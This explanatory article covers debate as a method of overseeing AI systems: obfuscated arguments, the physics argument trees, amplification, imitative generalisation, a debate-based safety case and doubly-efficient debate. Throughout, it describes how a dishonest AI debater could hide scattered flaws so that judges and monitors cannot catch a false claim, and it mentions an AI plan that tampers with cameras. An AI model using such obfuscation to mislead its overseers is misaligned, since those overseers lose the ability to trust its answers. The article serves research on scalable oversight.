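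Debates could also get stuck in a loop. If a random draw decides whose choice of topic the debate follows, Alice can return to the same pointless question whenever she is picked, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can settle. Under the new rule, a debater has to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If both are willing, a random draw picks one of them, and if neither is, the debate ends. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because winning will more than make up for them. A dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to attack a sound argument never finds a mistake that would win them back. Barnes was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a procedure that usually ends in a draw is useless.

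Letting debaters answer with probabilities required a change in scoring. Suppose Bob says, correctly, that a claim is 98% likely, and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge just rewards whoever gave the better answer, Alice wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that people do best on average by stating what they really believe. One such rule takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two debaters gave to what turned out to be true.

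When the claim is true, Alice gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. When it is false, she loses ln(200), or about 5.3, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.01% and Bob gave it 2%. Her average result is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3, a loss of about 0.09 per claim. The rules then required debaters to maximise their average score instead of their chance of winning. The last change added conditional estimates, which let Bob say that two claims cannot both be true.

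The team also looked for outsiders who could win dishonestly under its rules. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face honest debaters trained by the team, and judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes planned to start with only a few people and, if the rules held up, to offer prizes for dishonest wins later.

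### Two pipes and a flaw nobody could name

The tactic that survived all these changes had already appeared in 2019, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued as follows:

- If a fluid loses no energy and stays at the same height, its pressure is lower where it flows faster (the Bernoulli principle).
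- The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
- Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
- So water squirts further from the pipe with the higher pressure.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not say where the error was. She was playing both sides, so neither debater was hiding anything from the other. But the example depends on how much one person knew about fluids, and a specialist might have found the error at once.

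The perpetual motion argument is short, and a judge might well have preferred it. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would then be comparing two whole arguments, and recursive debate is supposed to let the judge decide by looking at one small claim. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. The payments did not help either, because they reward a debater who knows which part to attack, and Bob would have had to pay even though he was only guessing.

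Barnes and colleagues also showed how an error can go undetected even when both debaters know a lot about every part of the question. Suppose the debaters can count something exactly in small blocks but can only estimate it for larger ranges, except for one very large range whose exact total they know. Alice claims a total for that range that is 8 too high. She estimates the count for each half, adds about 4 to each estimate and presents the results as exact. Bob can't estimate precisely enough to tell which half is wrong. Alice does the same at every later split, and the amount she has to add halves each time.

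If the range contains 2^20 blocks, the debate reaches a single block after 20 splits. At that level, Alice's counts are wrong for only about eight of the roughly one million blocks. If the choice at each split is random, the debate reaches one of the wrong blocks about once in 131,000 attempts (2^20 divided by 8). In the factoring example, the debaters had almost no information about where the flaw was. Here they have good estimates for every range, but the flaw is too small for those estimates to reveal.

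### The physics trees

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three as argument trees, one each about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Each node of a tree is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. In one tree, the dishonest answer to the top question is "It speeds up". Alice supports it by answering "yes" to two further questions, which together are supposed to imply that the object speeds up. Each "yes" rests on the answers to more questions. The tree fails if the answers below some node do not support the answer above them, or if one of Alice's answers is obviously worse than Bob's. At the early forks, Barnes and Christiano could not tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by going through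 every node.

One reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, Bob's probabilities spread the doubt evenly over the parts of Alice's argument, as they would if he knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically and that she would be excited to see someone do it. This is a serious gap, because the people who built the trees also judged that nobody could easily find the flaws. If other physicists could find them in a few minutes, the trees would only be bad arguments that had fooled a small group.

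Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, and that she and her colleagues had not robustly shown that people can produce such arguments at will. The team had come up with a number of them, "eyeballed" them and concluded that a debater who practised could become good at making them. Few people took part. The December report lists four people who joined many of the debates and four of the contractors. It does not record how often dishonest debaters tried obfuscation or how often it won. The trees are therefore evidence that skilled people can write such arguments about some physics puzzles, but not of how common the arguments would be elsewhere.

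Barnes and Christiano also give examples of the tactic from free-text debates, so it did not depend on the structured rounds. It is less clear how much the tactic helped in free text, since a dishonest debater who can write anything has easier ways to confuse a judge.

For comparison, the researchers drew parts of two honest trees, which looked uncomfortably similar to the dishonest ones. Each already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. In the tree for "Three bergs", only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. Both honest trees were fairly conjunctive, like the dishonest ones.

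Alice can make the conclusion of such a tree look doubtful without strongly disputing any step. The largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. Suppose Bob's argument needs 30 steps, and Alice gives each a 96% chance of being right. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is 0.96^30, or about 29%.

The judge then has to decide whether a step is practically certain or only very likely. According to Barnes and Christiano, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest debater to come out ahead, which they thought was probably too much to ask. The logarithmic scoring rule can produce such a threshold. If Bob says 99.9% and Alice says 96%, he scores about 0.04 more than she does when the step is right and about 3.7 less when it is wrong, so he breaks even only if the judge is 98.9% sure that it is right. A lay judge who is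 95% sure would favour Alice.

The honest tree for "Three bergs" also had a weak spot at node 9. Its author thought Bob would probably lose if the judge looked there, because the author had not considered which Wikipedia quotations could support that node. Bob would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air, which neorich's argument left out. A debater with the right answer can therefore lose because of how they chose to break it down.

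Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could recognise an obfuscated argument because it differs from the reasons that convinced the debater, but honest arguments often differ from those reasons too. An expert may see at a glance that the bubble makes no difference, but has to give a lay judge steps that the expert never consciously took. Barnes told Filan that in a mechanics debate she might find an argument fishy because it used forces where an energy argument would usually be simpler. In a quantum physics debate, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and the lay judges in her experiments were in roughly the same position.

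## The case that truth loses its advantage, premise by premise

If a lay judge cannot tell reasonable arguments from unreasonable ones, an honest debater may gain little from being right. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might reach well beyond physics puzzles. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

- A debater knows some things that only a long, conjunctive argument could show to a layperson.
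- A dishonest debater can defend a false claim with an argument of the same kind that has a few scattered flaws.
- Neither debater can find those flaws.
- The judge sees the same thing in both cases.

Suppose all four premises are true, and the judge accepts 70% of the arguments that fit this description when no spot check exposes an error. The judge then accepts 70% of Bob's correct arguments. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, 100 checks expose 9.8% of Alice's false arguments, so the judge accepts about 63% of them. With 20 levels of splitting instead of ten, the same number of checks exposes only about one false argument in 10,000, so the judge accepts false arguments almost as often as correct ones.

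A stricter judge does not help, because strictness lowers both rates together. Accepting every such argument makes the debate unsound, while rejecting them all makes it sound but incomplete. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes new debate rules, Barnes said she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can keep false claims out by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

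Rejecting them all would mean rejecting some true warnings, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Barnes explained to Filan how a debate could expose a dangerous plan. One copy of an AI system proposes the plan, and another objects that the plan would give the system a lot of power. If the critic can back this up, the developers train the system not to make such plans. If it cannot, and the plan otherwise looks good, they conclude that the plan is probably fine. A critic that could prove the danger only with a long, conjunctive argument would lose.

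In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) imagines an AI system whose model of the world predicts events no camera records, such as what a computer is doing. Developers who refuse to rely on that model fall behind their competitors, but those who rely on it without being able to question it may approve a plan that ends with the system tampering with the cameras.

### Do honest arguments have to be long?

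An expert who is rightly 90% sure of something often cannot, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step and that would make the layperson equally sure. According to Barnes and Christiano, this is because experts have concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and because they often trust those concepts from experience, without having derived them from anything simpler.

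In her 2025 comment, Barnes wondered whether the honest debaters in the physics experiments had used the wrong tactics, and thought it plausible that they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Alice gave each step of Bob's 30-step argument a 96% chance of being right, so the whole argument had only a 29% chance. If Bob had three independent arguments of that length, any one of which would be enough, the chance that at least one is right would be 1 − 0.706^3, or about 65%. With five, it would be about 82%.

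This helps Bob only if Alice cannot do the same. If she can build one obfuscated argument, she may be able to build three. The judge would also have to know that the arguments were independent and did not all depend on one hidden assumption.

For some knowledge, it is hard to see what independent evidence Bob could offer. Barnes's counterexample, which comes from Christiano, is about translation. A language model has read a great deal of English and a great deal of Klingon (the invented language from *Star Trek*), but no translations between them. It may still have learned to translate. Two copies of the model debate the meaning of a Klingon word before a judge who knows only English. Bob can cite passages that contain the word, but to interpret each passage the debaters must first agree on what its other words mean, which may be no easier. Bob also may not remember the passages, just as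 bilingual people cannot list all the sentences from which they learned a word.

Other knowledge that comes from patterns in data has the same problem. Suppose Bob says that a rule of thumb worked well on his training data. As Barnes told Filan, in the standard way to debate this, Bob says how well the rule worked on each half of the data, and Alice can dispute either figure. Repeatedly splitting the disputed half would narrow a million examples to one in only 20 splits. But an efficient learner keeps the rule and forgets the individual results, so Bob does not know the figures he would have to state.

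The premise therefore seems true of some knowledge, though nobody has measured how much. Barnes thought cases like the translation example might be relatively rare.

### Can every false claim get an obfuscated argument?

Barnes and Christiano only sketched their recipe for splitting a claim using propositions that are about 50% likely. In 2025, Barnes called it "definitely plausible" that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. People who know about one part of physics can usually infer something about other parts, so Alice may struggle to find subclaims on which Bob has no opinion.

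But Alice may not need a method that works for every claim. Training reinforces whatever wins, so a system that can obfuscate only some false answers will learn to give those.

The experiments do not show how common obfuscated arguments are. Barnes told Filan that even a negative result with people might not be convincing, because people do not normally argue this way, whereas AI systems trained on debate would get a lot of practice. Irving, replying to her 2025 comment, said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. If no obfuscated arguments appeared in those experiments, that is only weak evidence that they are rare.

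### When a debater can find the flaw

A debater whose concepts fit the argument tree can go almost straight to the flaw, however large the tree is. Barnes thinks this separates the proof of the primality test from the factoring example, because the debaters' mathematical concepts would let them quickly spot a false lemma in the proof.

Partial knowledge often isn't enough for Bob to reach the flaw, because he has to choose correctly at every fork. If he picks the false half 60% of the time, he gets through ten forks with probability 0.6^10, or 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Even if he is right 90% of the time, he reaches the flaw in only 35% of debates with ten forks and 12% of debates with 20.

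Alice also chooses how to divide her claim, so she can look for a division that does not fit Bob's concepts. In a mechanics problem, Bob may know from the conservation of energy that her answer is impossible. If her argument is entirely about forces, he knows that it contains an error but not where the error is.

All of this assumes the debaters are evenly matched. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that Bob should have the same heuristics as Alice and be able to see her reasoning or the information she uses.

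### Looking for marks of dishonesty

The honest and dishonest physics trees looked alike, and limiting the length of arguments would not give the judge a general way to detect obfuscation. If the rules allowed only arguments that the judge could check in full, no flaw could stay hidden, but the rules would also exclude honest arguments as long as those in the physics debates. Such a limit gains soundness by giving up completeness.

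A rule against conjunctive arguments would be worse, because it would exclude ordinary mathematical proofs. Distrusting debaters whose arguments differ from the reasoning that convinced them would also penalise honest experts, especially when they rely on trained intuition.

One reader of Barnes and Christiano suggested that Bob start a new debate about whether Alice's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected Bob's reasons to be hard to defend. Bob might say that he has solved many physics problems and that Alice's approach tends to make things messy. Alice can reply that in her experience it works well. The judge would then have to settle a dispute about patterns learned from experience, a kind of dispute that debate handles badly.

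The suggestion works better when Bob can state a reason, as he can in the factoring example. Barnes also told Filan that developers could use monitors to look for anything suspicious, or ban styles of argument that seem manipulative. These measures might stop a lot of bad rhetoric, but every step of an obfuscated argument can be plain and reasonable. An expert may find the whole argument odd, but Alice still wins if Bob cannot tell the judge why.

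### The limit if nobody can find the flaw

Another reader asked why the debaters could not write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote and attack passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down. The 2018 theorem also covered arguments far too long to write out.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with only polynomial time can establish only conclusions in a smaller class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited computing power who sends Arthur a single message of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time and can make random choices, for example about which parts of the message to check. A yes-or-no question is in MA if Arthur has a checking procedure with two properties:

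- If the correct answer is yes, some message makes him accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the correct answer is no, every message makes him accept with a probability of at most 1/3.

This class is NP with a judge who can use random numbers and occasionally make mistakes. NP was the class for debates with a single statement, so on this view longer debates lose nearly everything they had seemed to add. An AI system also has to find the message itself, without Merlin's unlimited computing power.

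The reason is simplest for a fully conjunctive argument. If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, his choices are no better than random, so the debate is equivalent to one debater writing an argument and a judge checking random parts of it. Barnes told Filan that the equivalence was less clear for arguments with alternatives, where one branch can fail while another still supports the conclusion. She and her colleagues were not sure they had got all the proofs right.

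Random checks are still enough if an argument is small, or so robust that its conclusion can be false only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion required errors in 10% of the leaves, 29 random checks would find an error 95% of the time (1 − 0.9^29), however large the tree. With a single flaw among a million leaves, the judge would need 950,000 checks to do as well. Barnes said in 2025 that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree gives the judge evidence about which debater is dishonest.

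These limits still allow arguments that no unaided person could understand, because an AI model trained to imitate human judges could check them. But the arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough.

### The same problem without an opponent

Iterated amplification, a related method proposed by Christiano, trains AI assistants without an opposing debater. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing those to an AI assistant. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the person and the old assistant working together, then give the person the new assistant and repeat. Each round adds a level to the tree of questions behind an answer.

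Barnes explained in the discussion of the 2020 report that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in this method is a division that includes questions the assistant cannot answer. For example, the person might look for a factor of a large number by dividing the range into intervals, as Alice did. If the assistant says "no" for every interval, the combined answer is that the number is prime. People cannot always tell such a division from a good one that leads to a correct answer without unpacking the entire tree. An unlucky division is enough to cause this, even if everyone is honest.

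Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano studied debate largely because it was easier to try out with people than amplification. A tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who don't know each other's context, but a debate about the same tree needs only two debaters and a judge. She expected any winning dishonest strategy in debate to correspond to a problem in amplification. In the discussion of *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that probably neither method can work with very large implicit trees, and cited the issues in Barnes's report.

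### Notes that carry what a model has learned

Debate and amplification both rely on reasoning that someone can set out in steps. For knowledge that comes from patterns in data, Barnes and Christiano looked to imitative generalisation, a method Christiano (2020) had already outlined in *Learning the prior*. Developers have a data set D with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and want answers to a different set of questions, D*, such as forecasts for the coming years. In ordinary training, they would fit a neural network to D and hope that it also worked on D*.

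In imitative generalisation, they instead search for background notes, Z, that help people predict the answers in D. The search maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every question x in D and its answer y. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone who trusts the notes gives to the correct answer. People then use the best notes to answer a random sample of questions from D*, and a model learns to imitate those answers.

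Barnes illustrated this with dog breeds. Every husky in D happens to be on snow, but some in D* are on grass, and the people labelling the pictures know nothing about breeds. One possible note is that a picture with a lot of snow shows a husky. Another is that a husky is a fluffy, wolf-like dog. Suppose there are 50 huskies in D, and people given either note assign the right label a probability of 95%. The sum is 50 × ln 0.95, or about −2.6, for either note. If people give the description of the dog a prior of 1 in 100 and the snow rule a prior of 1 in 10,000, the total is −7.2 for the description and −11.8 for the snow rule. The search selects the description because its total is higher, and the description also works for huskies on grass.

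Debaters could cite such notes. If the notes record that energy arguments are more reliable than force arguments for a certain kind of problem, Bob can quote them, and nobody has to go back through the old problems.

Obfuscation can return if the notes are too long to read. Christiano at first imagined that the notes, Z, might be a whole library, which people would consult through debate or amplification. The debaters would then have to argue about whether the whole library is plausible, which depends on a vast number of statements, and about what it implies for each new question. A few hidden flaws could spoil either argument. In the later discussion of *Learning the prior*, Christiano said he had moved away from very large notes, partly because of considerations that another participant identified as the obfuscated argument problem. He turned to the case where a person has plenty of time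 to study notes as large as the neural network itself.

Short notes have a different weakness, because they could consist only of the instruction "copy the output of this neural network". Suppose D has 10,000 pictures, the network gives the right label a probability of 99.9%, and people using descriptions of the breeds give it 95%. The log probabilities sum to about −10 for the network and −513 for the descriptions. If the descriptions have a prior of 1 in 100, the instruction to copy the network scores higher unless its prior is below roughly 1 in 10^220. Finding the instruction implausible is therefore not enough to exclude it. The developers need notes that people can understand and that predict about as well as the network does. Barnes suggested using the network itself, with labels for its parts such as "fur detector", and having people judge whether the labelled structure makes sense.

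Christiano describes a further problem in *My research methodology*. Suppose the best notes describe the world in terms of atoms and already predict all the data. Adding a sentence that links those atoms to something people care about, such as whether a camera shows what is really there, would not improve any prediction. It would lower the prior, because two statements together are never more likely than one of them alone, so the search would leave it out. Christiano concedes that the literal story is impossible, since a computer cannot simulate itself in such detail, but thinks a milder version could happen.

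Imitative generalisation thus avoids obfuscation only while people can study the notes directly. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work.

### Two hopes, and a safety case that depends on them

In her comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes divided the remaining hopes about obfuscated arguments into two classes. One is that the problem rarely comes up in practice, either because debaters cannot construct obfuscated arguments for most false claims or because an honest debater can usually find a compact argument that does not depend on every detail. Experiments could test this.

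The other hope is for new rules that distinguish obfuscated arguments from those that follow the structure of the debaters' own understanding, where the debaters could easily say which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Such rules would let a judge trust some long, fragile arguments without also trusting obfuscated ones. They would still not cover all of an AI system's knowledge, because some of it may have no supporting argument that people can understand.

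*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, shows how much could depend on these hopes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that works inside an offline data centre, doing AI research for a company. A 12-hour run might replace one or two weeks of human work. They exclude questions that involve value judgements.

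Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that expands the whole argument tree and asks a judge about every path. They need to show that debate gives almost the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. They name obfuscated arguments as the main way the first claim could fail. The second could also fail, because some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where a researcher's taste may be hard to defend with deductive arguments.

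Under a stricter test proposed for the agent's final paper, the company uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. Repetition alone would do little against obfuscation. If each debate followed a random path through a tree with one false leaf in 1,024, a false paper would pass all 100 of 100 debates about 91% of the time.

Buhl and colleagues rely instead on a newer form of debate that is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. When small errors in the subclaims could change the conclusion, this form of debate gives no answer. They consider this safe, but not very useful if it happens on a large share of the relevant questions. Their safety case therefore needs evidence that, for most tasks, small errors would not change the outcome. They were not yet sure how to support this claim and left the space for the evidence blank.

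## Doubly-efficient debate, in which the whole argument is written out

An obfuscated argument succeeds because the honest debater cannot examine every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) avoid this problem by restricting debate to arguments that an AI system can write out in full, though the judge still checks only a tiny part.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a language model that drafts laws and contracts. A single character can matter in these texts, and they cite a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. To train the model on human feedback in the ordinary way, developers would have to pay lawyers to read every draft in full. The researchers want to get a reliable verdict on the whole contract by showing a person only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

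### Human judgement as an oracle

People can judge whether a contract is clear or a study is badly flawed, but nobody can write a program that makes these judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no in one step. A task is then a set of instructions, some mechanical and some that consult the oracle. The oracle can also supply other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

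When a debater consults the oracle, the debater is predicting what a person would say, and may lie about its prediction. A real person answers only when the judge consults the oracle, so only the judge's questions count towards the human effort.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and gives these instructions:

- Search the literature for studies of caffeine consumption and learning in college students.
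- Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.
- Keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
- Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, and look for reasons why the results differ.

If the search finds 400 studies, someone who supervised the review directly would have to make about 400 judgements about flaws. The debate needs at most one:

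1. Alice writes out the whole review. For each study, she quotes the relevant passages and records the answer she expects a person to give. She then writes out every line of the statistics and concludes that caffeine helps.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. For example, he says that study 212 has a clear flaw, although Alice recorded that it has none.
3. The judge checks only that step. A person reads the passages about study 212 and says whether the flaw is clear. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

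Here Alice is simply the debater who writes the argument, and either debater may be the honest one.

### Why the honest side wins

In the first version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give a short proof. If Alice's conclusion is correct, she can follow the instructions and record what happens. Every step will pass the check, so it does not matter which one Bob names.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, Bob can find an error by following the same instructions and comparing his record with hers. The records end differently, so they must first differ at some line. Both records agree on everything that line depends on, so Alice's version of it does not follow, and Bob wins by naming that line.

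If the full computation has T steps, each debater needs time proportional to T log T. The factor log T comes from keeping track of the position in the record, and is about 20 for a million steps. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the work is feasible for both the honest debater and the judge.

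The dishonest debater can still lose with unlimited computing power. Even if Alice could search 10^30 possible reviews for the most misleading one, she would have to write down a record, and any record with a false conclusion contains a wrong step. For tasks of this kind, the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie has been proved correct.

The theorem shows that the honest side has a computationally efficient winning strategy, but not that training will find it. After training, people no longer answer the judge's questions, and the developers trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw, so they depend on Bob to keep reporting flaws when no person is checking.

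### Why a flaw cannot stay hidden

In the earlier tree with 1,024 leaves, neither debater knew which leaf was false. In a doubly-efficient debate, Bob can predict what a person would say about each leaf, so he goes through all 1,024 and names the false one. The judge then checks that leaf.

The factoring trick fails for a related reason. Alice cannot write "there is no divisor in this interval" as a single step, because a person could not check it. She would have to list every candidate divisor on its own line, which would take up to about 10^308 lines for RSA-2048. Any false argument she can write out in full is short enough for Bob to check.

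In another version of the protocol, Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the computation, instead of handing over the full record. Bob says whether the first or the second half contains an error, and they repeat this on the half he chose. Narrowing a million steps down to one takes 20 rounds. Unlike in the prime-counting debate, Bob can always tell which half is wrong by running the computation himself.

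All this assumes that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. They leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, and what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly, which is a more serious problem when the errors are systematic.

### Plans that come with a justification

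In the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the instructions. A researcher might instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and let the AI system devise a plan, justify each part and carry it out. The plan and its justification together form what complexity theorists call a witness, which is information that makes a claim checkable. For example, a number's factors make it possible to check that the number isn't prime.

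The debate then begins with an extra move, in which Alice presents the witness. Her instructions are now to confirm that the justification of each part of the plan is clearly correct, and then to carry out the plan. She writes all this down, and Bob looks for a wrong step as before. He might object to the plan's reason for requiring six weeks of caffeine, or to one number in the statistics. The judge still makes at most one human judgement.

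Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired effect. The theorem does not make good plans easier to find. Alice, the honest debater, needs little computing power once she has a witness, but she may need far more to find one, and she loses if a sound plan exists but she cannot find it.

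### When people give different answers

People will sometimes disagree about whether a flaw is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that picks a person at random and reports that person's answer. Alice then has to predict a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a randomly chosen person would find a clear flaw in study 212.

The review needs a definite answer to continue, so the debaters draw one at random using Alice's probability. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1, with separate copies of the debaters ensuring that neither number can depend on the other. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 sum to 1.43, which becomes 0.43. This is below Alice's probability of 0.75, so she records that the study is flawed and leaves it out. If at least one of the two numbers is truly random, the result is too, and a dishonest debater cannot steer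 it.

After any step, Bob can stop the debate and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people the question. If the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins; otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the final line of Alice's record decides the outcome.

Because of this tolerance, Alice could make every probability wrong by too little for Bob to challenge, and the errors could add up over a long computation. Barnes and colleagues similarly spread an error thinly in the block-counting example. To rule out such a buildup of errors, the theorem requires that small changes in the oracle's probabilities cannot change the outcome much. If no probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than K × δ, for some number K.

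Suppose someone puts a yes-or-no question to 1,000 people, and each recorded answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. These errors change the expected share of yes answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a count of whether the number of yes answers is odd or even will be right only about 57% of the time, because one wrong answer is enough to flip the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same contrast, and think a statistic that sensitive to single errors would be almost meaningless to compute anyway.

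The protocol lowers the tolerance as K grows, so that Alice's undetected errors together change the final probability by at most 1/150. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5. Holding the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 98%.

The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, though it can still be very large. With the constants in the paper and K = 1, the judge compares Alice's probability with the share of human answers to within 1/600, and collects 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million. If following the instructions meant consulting people a million times, doing so would take less human effort than the debate. The proof uses generous margins, so a more careful analysis could lower this number, but if the true share is 3/4, just getting the standard error down to 1/600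 takes 67,500 answers. The result therefore establishes how human effort grows with the length of the task, but does not provide a procedure that is ready to use.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of this proof in Lean 4, mainly to learn the language, which lets a computer check every deduction. This version takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of the debaters. Its constants also differ from the paper's, and the researchers advise readers to trust the Lean ones. The computer check confirms the mathematics but not the assumption that debaters can predict human answers so well.

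### Two computers looking for their first disagreement

Computer scientists had already used two competing parties to check outsourced computations. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum describe a client who sends the same job to several servers and gets the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. They built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers.

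In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain how the client settles a disagreement between two servers. The servers begin in the same state and end in different ones, so at some step they must have gone from the same state to different states. The client finds this step by comparing short digital fingerprints of the servers' states, repeatedly halving the range of steps it could be in, and then reruns only that step.

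Arun and colleagues use this approach to check the training of neural networks. The client finds the training step at which the servers diverged, then the first operation within that step where they did. Rerunning that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. With a mathematical proof, the client would need only one server, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

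Their method requires honest servers to get the same results, down to the last bit. Different chips often add numbers in different orders, so their rounding differs slightly. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes them all use the same order, which added about 60% overhead to running or training a small Llama model.

Nobody can make human judgement reproducible in this way. Two honest debaters may predict 74% and 75% for the same question, so their first disagreement does not show that either is lying. The version of doubly-efficient debate for varying answers therefore needs a tolerance and a limit on K.

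Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, similarly note that the older protocols suit fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the client can read in full. They apply the idea to a case without such a specification, in which a researcher wants to know which of two AI models more accurately predicts how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require an expensive laboratory experiment. If at least one of two competing provers is honest, the researcher can choose a model almost as accurate as the better one after a single experiment.

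The provers do the rest of the work. In the general case, they have to find the inputs on which the two models disagree, which can take around 2^d queries for d-bit inputs, or about a trillion for 40-bit inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that if the provers can examine the models only by querying them, no general protocol with this kind of accuracy guarantee can avoid exponentially many queries.

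### Why the proof has to hold for any oracle

An earlier theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that an all-powerful but untrusted prover with no opponent can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the usual proof does not work when the computation depends on human judgement.

It turns the computation into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right result for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. With x = 3 and y = 5, the second formula gives 1 − (−2)(−4) = −7. This value has no meaning in logic, but evaluating the formula at other numbers helps the judge, because a prover who lies about the formula will almost certainly be caught at a randomly chosen point.

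The judge cannot do this with a person. A question about study 212 can be encoded as a string of zeros and ones, but nobody can answer a question in which some of those digits are 3 or 5. The difficulty goes beyond this one proof, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false for some black boxes. So is the PCP theorem, another central result about checking long proofs by reading a few bits. The work on single-prover proofs in *How to Avoid Debate* starts from the same obstacle.

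A theorem "relativises" if it remains true when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The doubly-efficient debate theorem relativises because its proof doesn't depend on how the oracle works. Bob finds the first line where the records differ, and the judge asks the oracle an ordinary question about it. The 2018 theorem relativises too, since the judge only has to consult the oracle at the end of the game.

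This property is necessary if the oracle stands for human judgement, but it does not make the other assumptions realistic. In particular, the debaters can still consult the oracle as often as they like.

### The length of the written argument

The main difficulty is that T, the number of steps in a version that people could check, can be very large. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to think that such a version always exists. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and on a common assumption in computer science, one can reproduce the other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. But a polynomial increase can be enormous. If an AI system solves a problem in a million steps and the human-checkable version takes the square of that number, the debaters have to write out a trillion steps.

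Rules of thumb that a model learned from its training data could be even harder to justify in full, because a justification that people could check might be as long as the whole dataset. Doubly-efficient debate therefore cannot help in cases like the Klingon translation unless someone finds a much shorter justification.

The protocol therefore stays within MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano described for debaters with limited computing power. The theorems about plans with a justification cover NP and, if K is small, MA, with human judgement added as an oracle. Their contribution is to reduce the human effort, because Bob can point the judge to a flaw that random checks would probably miss.

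A true claim still cannot win if its only checkable justification is too long to write out. Letting Alice write a short version and expand only the steps that Bob disputes would allow obfuscated arguments again, because she could include steps that neither debater can assess.

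## Planted test questions as a check on claimed knowledge

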